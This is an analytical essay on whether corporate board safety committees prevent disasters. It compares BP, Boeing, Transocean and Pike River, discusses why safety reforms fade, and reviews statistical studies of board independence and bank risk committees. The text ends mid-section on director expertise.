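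At both BP and Boeing, the next serious accident came from a different part of the business than the one that had prompted reform. BP reformed after a refinery explosion, and its next disaster was at an offshore well. Boeing's temporary committee studied design and development after two crashes in which flight-control software had pushed the nose down. The next serious accident came from the factory, even though the permanent committee's mandate included manufacturing. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a board that has just had a disaster would do well to ask which part of the company its reforms will reach last.

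Boeing published some signs of progress in 2024. Employees made over six times as many Speak Up reports in the first two months of the year as in the same months of 2023. The increase could reflect more trust, more defects, or Boeing's push for reports after the accident. A survey asked the staff who act for the FAA whether they had experienced interference in the past year, and 12.1 percent said yes, down from 13.9 percent in 2022. About 600 people answered. If a similar number answered in 2022, the drop amounts to roughly 11 people, so establishing a trend would take several more years. More importantly, about one in eight still reported interference after Boeing had reorganised to prevent it.

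The panel asked Boeing for data on whether the measures to protect these staff were working, and Boeing did not produce any. The panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the measures' effect. A board safety committee could have asked for the same data, but if it did, Boeing still seems to have had no figures to show the panel.

Boeing employees in every kind of job, as well as FAA staff, told the panel they doubted the changes would last. Part of the problem was that Boeing had decided to leave its existing safety processes alone and run the new system beside them. The panel also quoted the psychologist James Reason, who wrote in 1997 that companies' dramatic conversions to safety after a bad accident are often short-lived. Because Boeing had not finished its planned changes, the panel asked for continued review from inside and outside the company.

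The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), a statement on the panel's work, accepts all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Boeing is responsible for 44, the FAA for seven and both for two, and the FAA promised to track each one. Tracking can show that Boeing has written a procedure or appointed someone, but the panel's experience with the new supervisors suggests that someone should also ask the engineers about these changes.

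### Comparing the four committees

The table shows how each committee did on the four tests up to the accident or review that exposed it. For Transocean and Pike River, nothing indicates the committee was a response to an earlier disaster, so there is no interval to measure. "Unknown" means the published evidence is inconclusive.

| Committee | Form | Activity | Authority | Effect | From the earlier disaster to the next serious accident |
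|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP, strengthened after Texas City (2005) | Passed | Probably passed: safety data every quarter | Unknown | Doubtful: reforms had not properly reached Macondo | 5.1 years |
| Boeing, created after the 737 MAX crashes (2019) | Passed | Unknown: a reporting route exists, but no meeting record | Partly known: a say in judging executives | Doubtful: many changes incomplete in 2024 | 4.8 years |
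| Transocean (2010) | Passed | Weak: one meeting in the year | Weak: another committee set the safety targets | Unknown | Does not apply |
| Pike River Coal (2010) | Passed | Failed: 13 months without a meeting | Weak: gave way to managers | Unknown | Does not apply |

All four committees still existed, so checking only for their existence would not have revealed any decay. One had clearly decayed. Transocean's may have too, but one year of figures isn't enough to tell whether it decayed or never did much. Neither committee at the two companies that reformed after a disaster was shown to have decayed. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because both companies had another serious accident about five years later, and in both cases investigators found reforms that managers had announced but not fully carried out.

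These numbers can't be used to estimate a rate for companies in general. Even a random sample of four with one case of decay would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 1 and 81 percent, at 95 percent confidence. These four were not drawn at random, since Pike River, Transocean and BP became well documented because people died and investigators obtained the papers.

The Boeing case comes closest to a fair test. Congress ordered the review three years before the Alaska Airlines accident, in response to the 2018 and 2019 crashes, so the panel would have reported even without another accident. Its findings about unfinished reforms also rest on interviews and surveys that mostly do not depend on hindsight. If legislators routinely ordered a review like this a few years after each large safety reform, researchers could count how many reforms had decayed without waiting for the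 next disaster.

The comparison also lacks any company with a reputation for having changed permanently. Exxon, whose tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, is an obvious candidate. Such a company would need the same scrutiny as BP, covering how often the directors met, which warnings reached them, and what they made managers stop. A long period without a disaster would not answer those questions. A fuller count would also include safety bodies at the coal company Massey Energy, at NASA and at the nuclear operator FirstEnergy, as well as companies with court-appointed monitors, such as PG&E and Princess Cruise Lines.

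Ordinary company reports would help only in part. In a study cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Ceres, a group that works with institutional investors, reviewed annual filings by ten of the largest oil and gas companies in early 2011, less than a year after Deepwater Horizon, and judged that none of them reported well on the risks of deepwater drilling. But Transocean published how many times each of its committees had met. Researchers could collect such figures for many listed companies, including those that never had a disaster, and compare the years just after a reform with later ones. This would be an easy way to find committees that had stopped meeting, but it would not have identified the problem at BP, where the committee received its data every quarter.

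## Why reforms weaken over time

Of the four committees, only Pike River's had clearly weakened, so most of the evidence on why reforms fade comes from drug companies, chemical plants and NASA rather than from boards. Researchers have blamed quiet years, cost pressure, familiar warnings, staff turnover and misleading indicators. Each explanation has some supporting evidence but fits at least one case poorly.

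### Quiet years

Just after a disaster, it is obvious why a company should spend money on safety. But if the spending prevents accidents for a few years, a manager who wants the money for something else can cite the lack of accidents as a reason to cut it.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, tested a version of this idea. They began with NASA's two space shuttle disasters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and concluded that a serious error pushes an organisation towards safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency or innovation. As the effect on safety weakens, the other aims return and lead to new errors.

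They then tested the theory on every drug company that introduced a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, between 1997 and 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that they treated three events as signs of a serious error: a drug withdrawn for safety reasons, an FDA refusal to approve a new drug, or a new boxed warning on a label. Of the 146 companies, 48 had at least one. Afterwards, these companies applied for significantly fewer patents, which the researchers took as a sign of less attention to innovation. The companies also tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, which the researchers took as signs of attention to safety. Over time this caution declined. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample showed a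 company doing equally well at innovation and safety.

This is better evidence than most, because the researchers chose companies by the drugs they sold, whether or not they had a serious error, and saw activity rise before it fell. But a company may need more trials to satisfy the FDA after a refusal, and when those trials end, testing falls even if nobody has forgotten anything. A third of the companies also had a serious error within eight years, while a refinery may go decades without an explosion, so the timing may not apply to refineries. Polidoro, in *Never Again… Until Next Time*, calls complacency the most common cause of forgetting, but counts of patents, trials and articles cannot show why managers lost interest.

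Liu and Triantis simulated this theory in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*. Between errors, attention to safety falls at a rate proportional to its current level, so the share left after t years is e^(−t/T), where T is a constant that sets the speed of forgetting. If T were five years, 37 percent would remain after five years and 14 percent after ten. The model uses no new data, so a company cannot use it to estimate its own T. In the simulations, companies that emphasised safety made fewer errors and therefore learned less from failure.

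Liu and Triantis also cite a study of orbital launches by Madsen and Desai, who found that knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly than knowledge gained from success. The lessons of a disaster may therefore last longer than most. BP also fits the theory poorly, because the Macondo blowout came only five years after Texas City, and in 2009 the workplace safety regulator was still pursuing the company over the refinery.

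### Cost, effort and drift

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought that the everyday pressures of work would weaken safety even if everyone remembered the last accident. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures move work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

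People may not notice that a reform has weakened, because hazardous plants have several safety barriers and removing one has no visible effect. Suppose that a dangerous situation arises ten times a year, and that four independent barriers can each prevent an accident but fail one time in ten. The plant averages one accident every 1,000 years. If someone disables one barrier to save time, it averages one every 100 years. The risk has risen tenfold, but the chance of a decade without an accident has fallen only from 99 to 90 percent.

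Each decision can also look sensible to the person who makes it. Rasmussen traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to separate choices about loads, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, made in different parts of the shipping business. He argued that a safety campaign can counter this drift, but only as long as the campaign lasts. If he was right, the effects of one-off training after a disaster should fade, and a permanent inspection programme is more likely to keep working.

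Rasmussen drew his evidence largely from accident inquiries, including those into Bhopal and Chernobyl, so it has the same selection problem as most research on this subject. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that his theory is coherent but not how often real companies drift.

An example from Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, shows how small the steps can be. After a fire at Feyzin killed 18 people in 1966, a company wrote new standards for liquefied petroleum gas, publicised them, inspected its equipment and spent £30,000 improving one plant. Kletz recounts in *Accidents of the Next 15 Years?* (2008) that someone later fitted that plant with a brass valve of a type stocked for central heating and domestic water, and it leaked. Nobody who installed the valve, approved the job, used the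 pipe or walked past had noticed anything wrong. The company had not cut its safety budget, so this looks more like Rasmussen's pull towards less effort than his pressure to save money.

Safety can also save money. Hayes and Gil (2004), in *Continuing Our Journey in Safety*, put the average cost of a serious incident at a BP process plant at $2 million to $10 million. Hayes was BP's group safety director. In 2001, BP had three incidents that cost more than $50 million and one that cost close to $300 million. Cost pressure therefore weakens safety mainly when managers count this year's savings and ignore accident losses that their successors may bear.

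### Warnings that become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch Challenger, called a related process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see a problem the design does not allow for, examine it and decide to continue. When no harm follows, they take the same problem less seriously the next time. This can happen without anyone breaking rules or hiding anything.

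Before Columbia was lost, material had come off during earlier shuttle launches without causing a disaster, and managers began to believe that it never would. Carolyn Merritt, the former head of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, put the number of such launches at 107, according to Oil & Gas Journal, though she may have confused it with the number of Columbia's last mission, STS-107. By the doctors' 3/n shortcut, even 107 harmless launches would be compatible with a risk of up to 3/107, or about one disaster in every 36 launches.

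Something similar may have happened at Macondo. On March 8, 2010, six weeks before the blowout, oil and gas flowed up the well for 33 minutes before anyone realised. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP did nothing about the slow response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). Fixing the problem may have seemed less urgent because the crew had survived.

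Bhopal fits this explanation less well. On Merritt's account, Union Carbide knew of the dangers at its Indian plant and had decided to close it, but the Indian government persuaded the company to keep it open to preserve jobs. If so, the company understood the warning but gave in to pressure, so training people to recognise hazards would not have helped much, though a board committee able to insist on the closure might have.

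### When people leave

*Stories to keep us safe* (Macleod, 2020) quotes Kletz on the problem of turnover: "Organisations have no memory. Only people have memories". The monthly safety newsletter that Kletz started at ICI in 1968 is a good example. It described accidents and how to prevent them, and its circulation grew from about 30 colleagues to about 2,500 people inside and outside the company. After Kletz retired in 1982, his successor kept it going for 18 months but then retired early, and ICI abandoned it.

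Memory of incidents can fade even when most of a company's staff remain. AIChE's *How to Communicate Accidents* reports that Barry Throness compared incidents in his company's safety database with what employees remembered. After three years, almost no employees remembered the incidents, despite written reports and redesigned training. Those who did had been directly involved or had been responsible for the corrective action. This was one company, but the result suggests that memory of a reform may depend on a few people, in which case their departure would matter more than overall turnover.

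Many of the people at NASA who remembered Challenger left in the 17 years before Columbia. BP had much less time between Texas City and the Macondo blowout, and Duane Wilson, a member of the Baker panel, should still have been serving as an adviser to its board when the well blew out. The directors could therefore probably consult someone who remembered Texas City well, but he was far removed from the drilling crews. At Pike River, the committee stopped meeting while John Dow, one of its two members, still chaired the board.

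### Why BP's lessons did not reach its drillers

A company can start safety reforms in response to explosions and end up counting falls and car crashes, as BP did. In 1987, fires and explosions at Grangemouth killed three contractors, and a court fined the company £750,000. Hayes and Gil describe that year as the start of BP's official "safety journey". BP made operating managers accountable for safety and gave them simple metrics. In the ten years to 2004, the rate of serious injuries fell tenfold.

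A drop that large in a workforce of about 250,000 was probably real, but it mostly measured a different danger from the one that had prompted the effort. The year before the Texas City explosion, Hayes and Gil admitted that many incidents were repeats and that BP had spent too little time acting on the lessons it shared.

After Texas City, people in the Gulf of Mexico still confused personal safety with the control of major hazards. Andrew Hopkins, an expert on industrial accidents, wrote books on both Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon blowout (Understanding Society, *Safety culture or safety behavior?*, 2018). Asked why nobody in the Gulf had focused on major hazards before the blowout, he said that when people there talked about safety, they meant personal safety (Future Media Training, *Learnings from the Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). A driller with few injuries could believe that the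 lessons of Texas City applied only to others.

The Chemical Safety Board found that Transocean, trade associations and US regulators, like BP, had relied too heavily on injury and death figures, according to SHP's *Process-safety oversights highlighted in Deepwater and Texas City* (2012). Regulators had given BP and Transocean prizes for their safety programmes. But BP's directors already had better measures in the Orange Book, so bad indicators cannot be the whole explanation. Even so, the drilling managers' performance agreements still used injury figures.

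### What the timing of decline can reveal

Another explanation is that journalists and the public move on after a disaster and the pressure on managers eases, as Polidoro told Becker's Hospital Review in *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*. The explanations differ on when a reform is likely to weaken.

| Expected decline | Cause | Case in favour | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
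| Gradual | Quiet years, cost and effort, familiar warnings, easy indicators | Drug companies' caution after serious errors | ICI's newsletter, which ended when one man retired |
| A drop when key people leave | Lost memory | ICI's newsletter | Pike River, where the committee lapsed under the same chairman |
| A drop when outsiders lose interest | Lost pressure | BP after the Grangemouth incidents of 2000, in the Baker panel's view | Texas City, where repairs lagged while the regulator was still inspecting |

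Gradual decline has the best statistical support, but the average across companies can fall gradually even if each company drops its reform all at once. Suppose that every company keeps its reform intact until its chief executive leaves, then drops it the same day, and that 15 percent of chief executives leave each year. Then 85 percent of reforms would be intact after one year, 72 percent after two and 44 percent after five. To distinguish gradual decline from sudden abandonment, researchers would have to line up each company's record by the date its chief executive left or its monitor's term ended, as well as by the date of the disaster.

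The most useful comparison for BP is between its operations in different countries. In Norway and Britain, where the law required it, BP and Transocean already used a more comprehensive approach to safety than in the Gulf, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Chemical Safety Board did not explain why BP had not brought that approach to the Gulf, especially after Texas City. Forgetting is a poor explanation, since BP was using the approach elsewhere at the time. The difference in legal requirements is a much better one, although wells, contractors and local habits also differed. The comparison shows that outside pressure can support a practice while the pressure lasts, but it is only indirect evidence of what happens when the pressure stops.

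### Reforms that never worked

All these explanations assume that the reforms fixed something to begin with. Choularton (2001) argues that organisations do learn from disasters, but often superficially, and that fundamental lessons are harder to learn. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, blames repeated disasters on the lack of an effective system for learning from the smaller incidents that precede them. On this view, a second disaster often exposes a weakness that the first reform never fixed.

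The drug companies are the best evidence against a strong version of this view, because they did change their behaviour before changing back. But more trials and articles show only that the companies did more, and they may have been no safer even at their most cautious. A reform at BP may have had an effect. After nitrogen killed five people and caused 21 serious incidents over four years, the company distributed an information pack on the gas's dangers. Hayes and Gil report that the number of serious incidents then fell "remarkably", though they give no later figure. But companies tend to produce such packs after an unusually bad run, when the number of incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

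Kletz observed that most of the accidents in his old newsletters were still recurring in 2008, but this is also weaker evidence of forgetting than it appears. By then ICI had closed or sold every plant it owned when he retired except its paint factories, so the newer accidents happened at other companies, some of which may never have learned the lesson.

For the two companies that reformed after a disaster, the rival view, that reforms were never fully carried out, fits better than decay does. Some Boeing engineers had never stopped reporting to their old supervisors, and BP and Transocean had never made an agreement on safety barriers at Macondo.

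## What studies of many firms show about board committees and safety

BP and Boeing are only two companies, and nobody knows how either would have fared without its reforms. Several researchers have instead compared many companies, looking at workplace injuries and at risk-taking by banks, with mixed results. Independent directors may reduce injuries, though one study found the opposite, and forcing banks to set up risk committees seems to have done little. None of these studies tested whether a board safety committee prevents explosions or crashes.

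### Why simple comparisons mislead

A simple comparison of injury rates at companies with and without a board safety committee would probably make committees look harmful, because a mining company has more reason to set one up than a software company does, and will have more injuries with or without one. Similarly, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that larger banks and those with more complex business were more likely to have a risk committee before the law required one.

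Comparing a company with its own past can also mislead. Its safety numbers might have improved anyway after a bad run, as may have happened with BP's information pack on nitrogen, and injury rates may be falling everywhere.

A method called difference-in-differences deals with some of this by comparing changes. Suppose that a new rule forces some companies to reform their boards while others already comply, and that these are their yearly injuries per 100 workers:

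| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that had to reform | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Companies that already complied | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is that the rule prevented two injuries, because injuries fell by three at the reformed companies and by one at the companies that didn't change their boards. Attributing the whole drop of three to the rule would ignore the improvement that happened without it. Comparing the groups only in the later period would make the reformed companies look worse, with 9 injuries against 7.

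The answer is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the rule, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it. The assumption is least believable when companies reform because of a recent accident. The better studies therefore use a law or court ruling that forced some companies to change regardless of their recent safety records.

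### Independent directors and injuries

In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on their boards and only independent directors on their audit, compensation and nominating committees. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang used injury records from 1996 to 2008 to compare companies that had to change their boards with companies that already complied. Their sample had 377 parent companies, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. The 88 companies that had to change ran nearly 1,600 workplaces, and the others ran more than 4,100 workplaces.

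Guo and Wang summarise their results in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Injury and illness rates at the 88 companies fell by 9 percent of the sample average, relative to the other companies. The likelihood that one of their workplaces would violate federal safety standards fell by 17 percent of the average. Moving to a fully independent audit committee also made workplaces considerably safer.

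Before the rules changed, the 88 companies had nearly 4.4 more injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers than the rest. Most of that gap must have had causes other than board independence, because a 9 percent fall would close it only if the average were about 49 injuries per 100 workers, which is far above any normal rate. A simple comparison of the two groups would have wrongly attributed the whole gap to board independence.

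Guo and Wang think that managers tend to spend too little on safety, and that independent directors, whose careers depend on shareholders' approval, correct this. The affected companies spent more on safety relative to their sales and assets, and became more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to safety. The improvement was greater where companies faced more media coverage and a higher risk of lawsuits over labour. It was concentrated in companies where long-term, employee-friendly institutions owned an above-median share. The improvement was smaller where companies had unions or faced strong competition, perhaps because these already limited how far managers could neglect safety.

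The large initial gap is also a reason for caution, because companies with many injuries have more room to improve and might have caught up without new directors. The study covers thousands of workplaces, but only 88 boards had to change.

A 2022 conference paper, *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, found the opposite. Injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards, and companies whose boards gained an independent majority became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. The paper used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US corporate governance law that preceded the 2003 listing rules, to study board independence. The abstract doesn't give the number of companies or the size of the increase in injuries.

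The two papers disagree about pay as well as injuries, so a difference in how they counted injuries probably can't explain the conflict. They may have studied different companies. Guo and Wang isolated companies that the listing rules forced to change, whereas the other paper's abstract describes companies that "transition to independent boards", some of which might have done so without the rules. Guo and Wang also analysed individual workplaces, so a company with a hundred factories affects their result much more than a company with one. If the other paper gave each company equal weight, its result would reflect smaller companies more.

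Ownership could also reverse the result. Suppose that independence prevents two injuries per 100 workers at companies with patient investors but causes one more at all other companies. Average injuries would then fall by 1.1 per 100 workers in a sample where 70 percent of companies have patient investors, but rise by 0.4 in a sample where 20 percent do. This is only a guess, because Guo and Wang did not report a rise at companies without such investors. But *Institutional Investor Activism and Employee Safety* found that injuries got worse at companies that activist institutions had targeted, so directors who listen to shareholders could plausibly make safety better or worse.

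Guo and Wang describe their sample and comparison in more detail, which is a reason to trust them more. But the two papers disagree about the direction of the same reforms' effect, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either. Neither is about safety committees, and a director could count as independent under the 2003 rules without knowing anything about machinery.

### Women directors and executives who can be sued

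Kaitlin Wowak, Yoonseock Son and Corinne Post studied 266 US companies from 2002 to 2011. *Corporate boards with more women in positions of power* (Roddel, 2025) reports that the companies with more women on their boards had fewer accidents and injuries. The link was considerably stronger when women held powerful positions on key board committees. The researchers found the same pattern for directors from racial and ethnic minorities, and suggest that boards pay more attention to people they tend to overlook once those people have formal power.

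No US law required companies to appoint women in those years, so companies that took safety seriously may have appointed more of them. *Do Women Executives Make Workplaces Safer?*, by Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, has the same limitation. It found fewer safety violations at companies with more women among senior executives, especially if the board also had more women. Lighter workloads for employees accounted for part of the link. The finding about committee positions is more interesting here because it suggests that a director's authority matters as well as her presence.

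Executives' legal duties may also affect safety. In January 2009 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Gantler v. Stephens* that executives who are not directors owe shareholders the same duties as directors do. The case was about the failed sale of a financial company, and whether the ruling applied to a company did not depend on whether it had recently had accidents. This makes the ruling useful for research on safety.

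*Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) used data from 2006 to 2011 to match workplaces of companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces, in the same industries, of companies incorporated elsewhere. After the ruling, yearly injuries at the Delaware companies fell by 0.636 per 100 full-time workers relative to the others, or 7.84 percent of the average. Severe injuries, which kept people off work or required a different or restricted job, fell by 0.615, or 10.51 percent. The two groups had followed similar trends before the ruling and diverged a year after it.

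Severe injuries account for nearly all of the decline (0.615 of 0.636). Severe injuries are harder to hide than minor ones, so this pattern is some evidence that the improvement was real and not a result of weaker reporting.

The effect was larger at companies where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board, as one would expect if the ruling caused it. It was also larger where those executives were powerful, judging by their pay relative to the chief executive's, and where the company already had a company-wide system for managing risk. Companies short of money improved less. Legal liability may therefore work best when executives have the power, systems and money to respond to it.

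All the affected companies are incorporated in Delaware, so anything else that happened to Delaware companies around 2009 could also explain the result. The financial crisis is the most obvious alternative explanation, but Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how profits, share returns or employment changed around the crisis.

### Social responsibility committees in Australia

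Only one of the injury studies measured whether a board had a committee with a remit close to safety. *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders* (Bentley, Farr-Warton and colleagues, 2024) examined board committees on corporate social responsibility, which usually includes a company's treatment of its employees and the environment. It used data from 2009 to 2021 on companies in the ASX 200, an index of large companies listed in Australia.

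Companies with such a committee scored about ten points higher on a 100-point measure of commitment to health and safety. The measure combined policies, a safety team, training and certification, so it mostly shows what a company had set up. In the following year, these companies also had 0.68 fewer injuries that caused lost work time per million hours worked. Once the researchers accounted for the commitment score, the remaining link between committees and injuries was too weak to distinguish from chance. This pattern would fit committees reducing injuries by getting managers to adopt safety policies and training.

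This result could also occur if the committees did nothing and the companies that set them up already had managers who cared about safety. No law required these companies to set up committees, so the study can't rule out that explanation. The study found no clear link between committees and accidents per employee, and the commitment score did not predict accidents either. The accident analysis covered only 262 yearly company records, compared with 680 for lost-time injuries.

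The injury figures are also weak. Companies supplied them, and even the full model explained less than 9 percent of the variation in lost-time injuries. The regression table shows lower rates in high-risk industries such as mining and construction than in other industries, but the accompanying text reports the opposite. If the table is right, the figures may depend a good deal on which companies publish them and how they count injuries.

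Executive pay was more consistently linked to safety. Australian companies that tied executives' pay to environmental, social and governance goals did better on both injury measures. The conference paper on Sarbanes-Oxley, whose findings on independent boards contradict Guo and Wang's, also found fewer injuries at companies that paid executives for safety. But such pay gives managers a reason to discourage the reporting of injuries as well as to prevent them.

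Research on what directors do about safety is even thinner. *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety* (Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues, 2021) searched the literature up to May 2017 and found 49 relevant studies. Sixteen contained only recommendations, and five more made recommendations that went far beyond their data. The reviewers had planned to compare the boards of companies with good employee health to those of companies with average or poor health, but could not because no study had made that comparison. Nor had any study tested how a board's activities affect health and safety. Later studies offer some evidence on who should sit on a board, but they have not observed directors at work to see whether asking for an audit or visiting a site makes a difference.

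### Risk committees at banks

Banks offer a better test of board committees because Congress made the committees compulsory. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. The committee had to have an independent chair and meet at least once a quarter. All its members had to understand risk management, and at least one needed experience in it. Banks had until 2015 to comply, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion.

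Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Their main comparison covered 52 banks that were above the threshold both when the law passed and in 2014. Of these, 38 already had a risk committee and 14 had to create one. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

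Requiring banks to have these board committees had no detectable effect on risk. Risk fell sharply after 2010 at the 14 banks that had to add them, but it fell even more at the 38 banks that already had them, and the difference was statistically insignificant. A before-and-after comparison of the 14 banks alone would have made the new committees look very effective.

A second test compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, on the assumption that they differed in little except the legal requirement, and also found no effect. The rules also required the largest banks to appoint a chief risk officer. Risk rose at the banks that had to make this appointment, by 23 percent of the median relative to other banks, but there were only four of them, so that result could easily be a fluke.

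The researchers later extended their data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), they report that risk fell significantly in 3 percent of the versions, rose significantly in 14 percent and did not change significantly in the rest. If the requirement had no effect, chance alone would produce a significant fall about 2.5 percent of the time at the usual 5 percent threshold, which is close to the 3 percent they found.

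The study had only 14 affected banks, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The comparison is also imperfect because risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks with committees and therefore had further to fall. However, leaving out 2008 and 2009 did not reveal a benefit on the main measure.

The most obvious explanation is decoupling, meaning that banks may have set up committees to satisfy the law without giving them any power. The researchers raise this possibility but can't test it, because their data cover the committees' form and some of their activity but little about their authority. They could check whether a committee stood alone, met every quarter and had an independent chair, but had no objective way to judge whether its members understood risk. Another explanation, in LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), is that the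 banks with the most to gain from a committee already had one.

Stulz and colleagues argue that a good risk committee need not reduce risk. Banks make money by taking risks, and shareholders can lose from too little risk as well as too much. Directors who trust their information may sensibly decide to take more risk. The researchers interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees and found that committees at large banks dealt with more than a full board could discuss properly, and that regulators' concerns took up much of their time. They also cite evidence that giving committees formal authority can impair communication and decisions across the whole board.

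This argument applies only partly to safety, because no board wants more accidents. But directors who trust their safety data might approve a faster drilling schedule or a smaller maintenance budget.

### Weak and strong risk functions

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012) seems to contradict the Dodd-Frank results. Ellul and Yerramilli scored large US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it, and their profits and share returns held up better. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores generally went on to have smaller extreme losses.

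Balasubramanyan and colleagues examined whether a bank had a risk committee, while Ellul and Yerramilli scored how strong a bank's committee and risk officer arrangements were, using measures such as how often the committee met and how much financial expertise its members had. Ellul and Yerramilli defined committees and risk officers so broadly that every bank in their sample had a committee every year, and every bank had a risk officer by 2008. It is quite possible that a strong committee helps but that forcing a reluctant bank to create one does not.

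Selection is a bigger problem for the finding about the strength of risk management. A cautious bank may both build a strong risk department and avoid dangerous loans, so the department may appear to cause caution that was already there. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to correct for this by using changes at comparable banks, but no law forced a random set of banks to strengthen their risk management.

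Other research that Balasubramanyan and colleagues review mostly fits the distinction. One study of the crisis found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had higher share returns, while having a risk committee made no difference. Another found that risk committees formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 had largely symbolic effects. A third, less encouraging study found that banks that hired chief risk officers went on to use more derivatives, which are contracts that can multiply gains and losses. Its explanation is "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks.

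### From injuries to catastrophes

Most of these studies measured common events, because statistical analysis requires many cases. Pooling data from thousands of workplaces greatly reduces the effect of chance on injury rates, but those rates still reveal little about the risk of an explosion. According to NACD, an American association for company directors, boards still often receive injury rates as evidence of progress, fifteen years after Deepwater Horizon.

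Guo and Wang's sample would have been far too small to study disasters directly. Their 88 affected companies over the five years after 2003 amount to 440 company-years. If each company averaged one disaster every 200 years, the expected number of disasters would be 2.2, or 1.1 if independent directors halved the rate, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The bank studies have a less obvious gap, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues removed failed and acquired banks from their main data. That left out the catastrophes Congress most wanted to prevent. Even their measure of extreme losses averages a bank's worst 5 percent of trading days, about 12 or 13 days a year, so a committee could prevent a rare collapse without changing that average much.

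Unlike the other disasters, the financial crisis hit many companies at once, so researchers could compare how banks with different arrangements for managing risk fared. Stulz and colleagues found no evidence that banks with a risk committee in 2006 did better, but Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk management did.

| Feature | Everyday injuries | Risk at banks in ordinary years | Results in the financial crisis |
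|---|---|---|---|
| More independent directors | One study found a fall, another a rise | Not tested here | Not tested here |
| A board committee exists | Weak and inconsistent link in Australia | No detectable effect of the legal requirement | No clear benefit |
| Strong risk management | Larger fall after the Gantler ruling | Smaller extreme losses | Smaller extreme losses and fewer bad loans |

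The evidence in the bottom row, on the strength of risk management, is the most favourable, but this is also the feature that companies were freest to choose.

Industrial disasters usually affect one company at a time, so this kind of comparison is hard to repeat for refineries or aircraft makers. Researchers could approximate it by counting leaks, small fires and failed safety equipment, which are more common than explosions and can have the same causes. They would also need to record what each board committee had the power to stop, because the bank studies suggest that knowing only whether a committee exists is unlikely to reveal much.

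## Whether directors need technical expertise

A committee with the power to stop a project must also be able to recognise when to stop it. After both the Texas City refinery explosion and the 737 MAX crashes, outsiders thought the directors knew too little about the technology and pressed for at least one who knew more. Such a director can probably ask better questions. But it is harder to find out what the new directors at BP and Boeing changed than who they were. And banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the 2008 crisis.

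### Independence, experience of risk and knowledge of the hazard

Independence from management, long experience of dangerous work, and understanding of the specific hazard are separate qualities in a director, though people often assume that one brings the others. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chairman and chief executive at the time of both crashes, was a longtime Boeing engineer who knew far more about aircraft than most of the board, but he could not independently oversee his own management.

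Directors can also be formally independent without being independent in practice. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did Boeing's Compensation Committee Play a Role in the 737 Max Scandal?* (2019) looks at the four directors who set Boeing executives' pay in 2011. It argues that two were new and not independent of the chief executive in spirit. The other two had sat together for years on the board of McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing bought in 1997, and in the article's view were unlikely to question each other's assumptions.

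General experience is also different from knowledge of the specific hazard. In July 2006, sixteen months after the Texas City explosion, BP (2006) announced that William Castell would join the committee that oversaw safety. He had spent much of his career running healthcare businesses, which have serious risks, but different ones from a refinery's. US banking law doesn't ensure such knowledge either. RMA (2020), a bankers' association for risk management, points out that the Dodd-Frank Act requires a risk expert on the board's risk committee but gives no criteria for one, whereas the rules under the earlier Sarbanes-Oxley Act define a financial expert.

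### The argument for expertise

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

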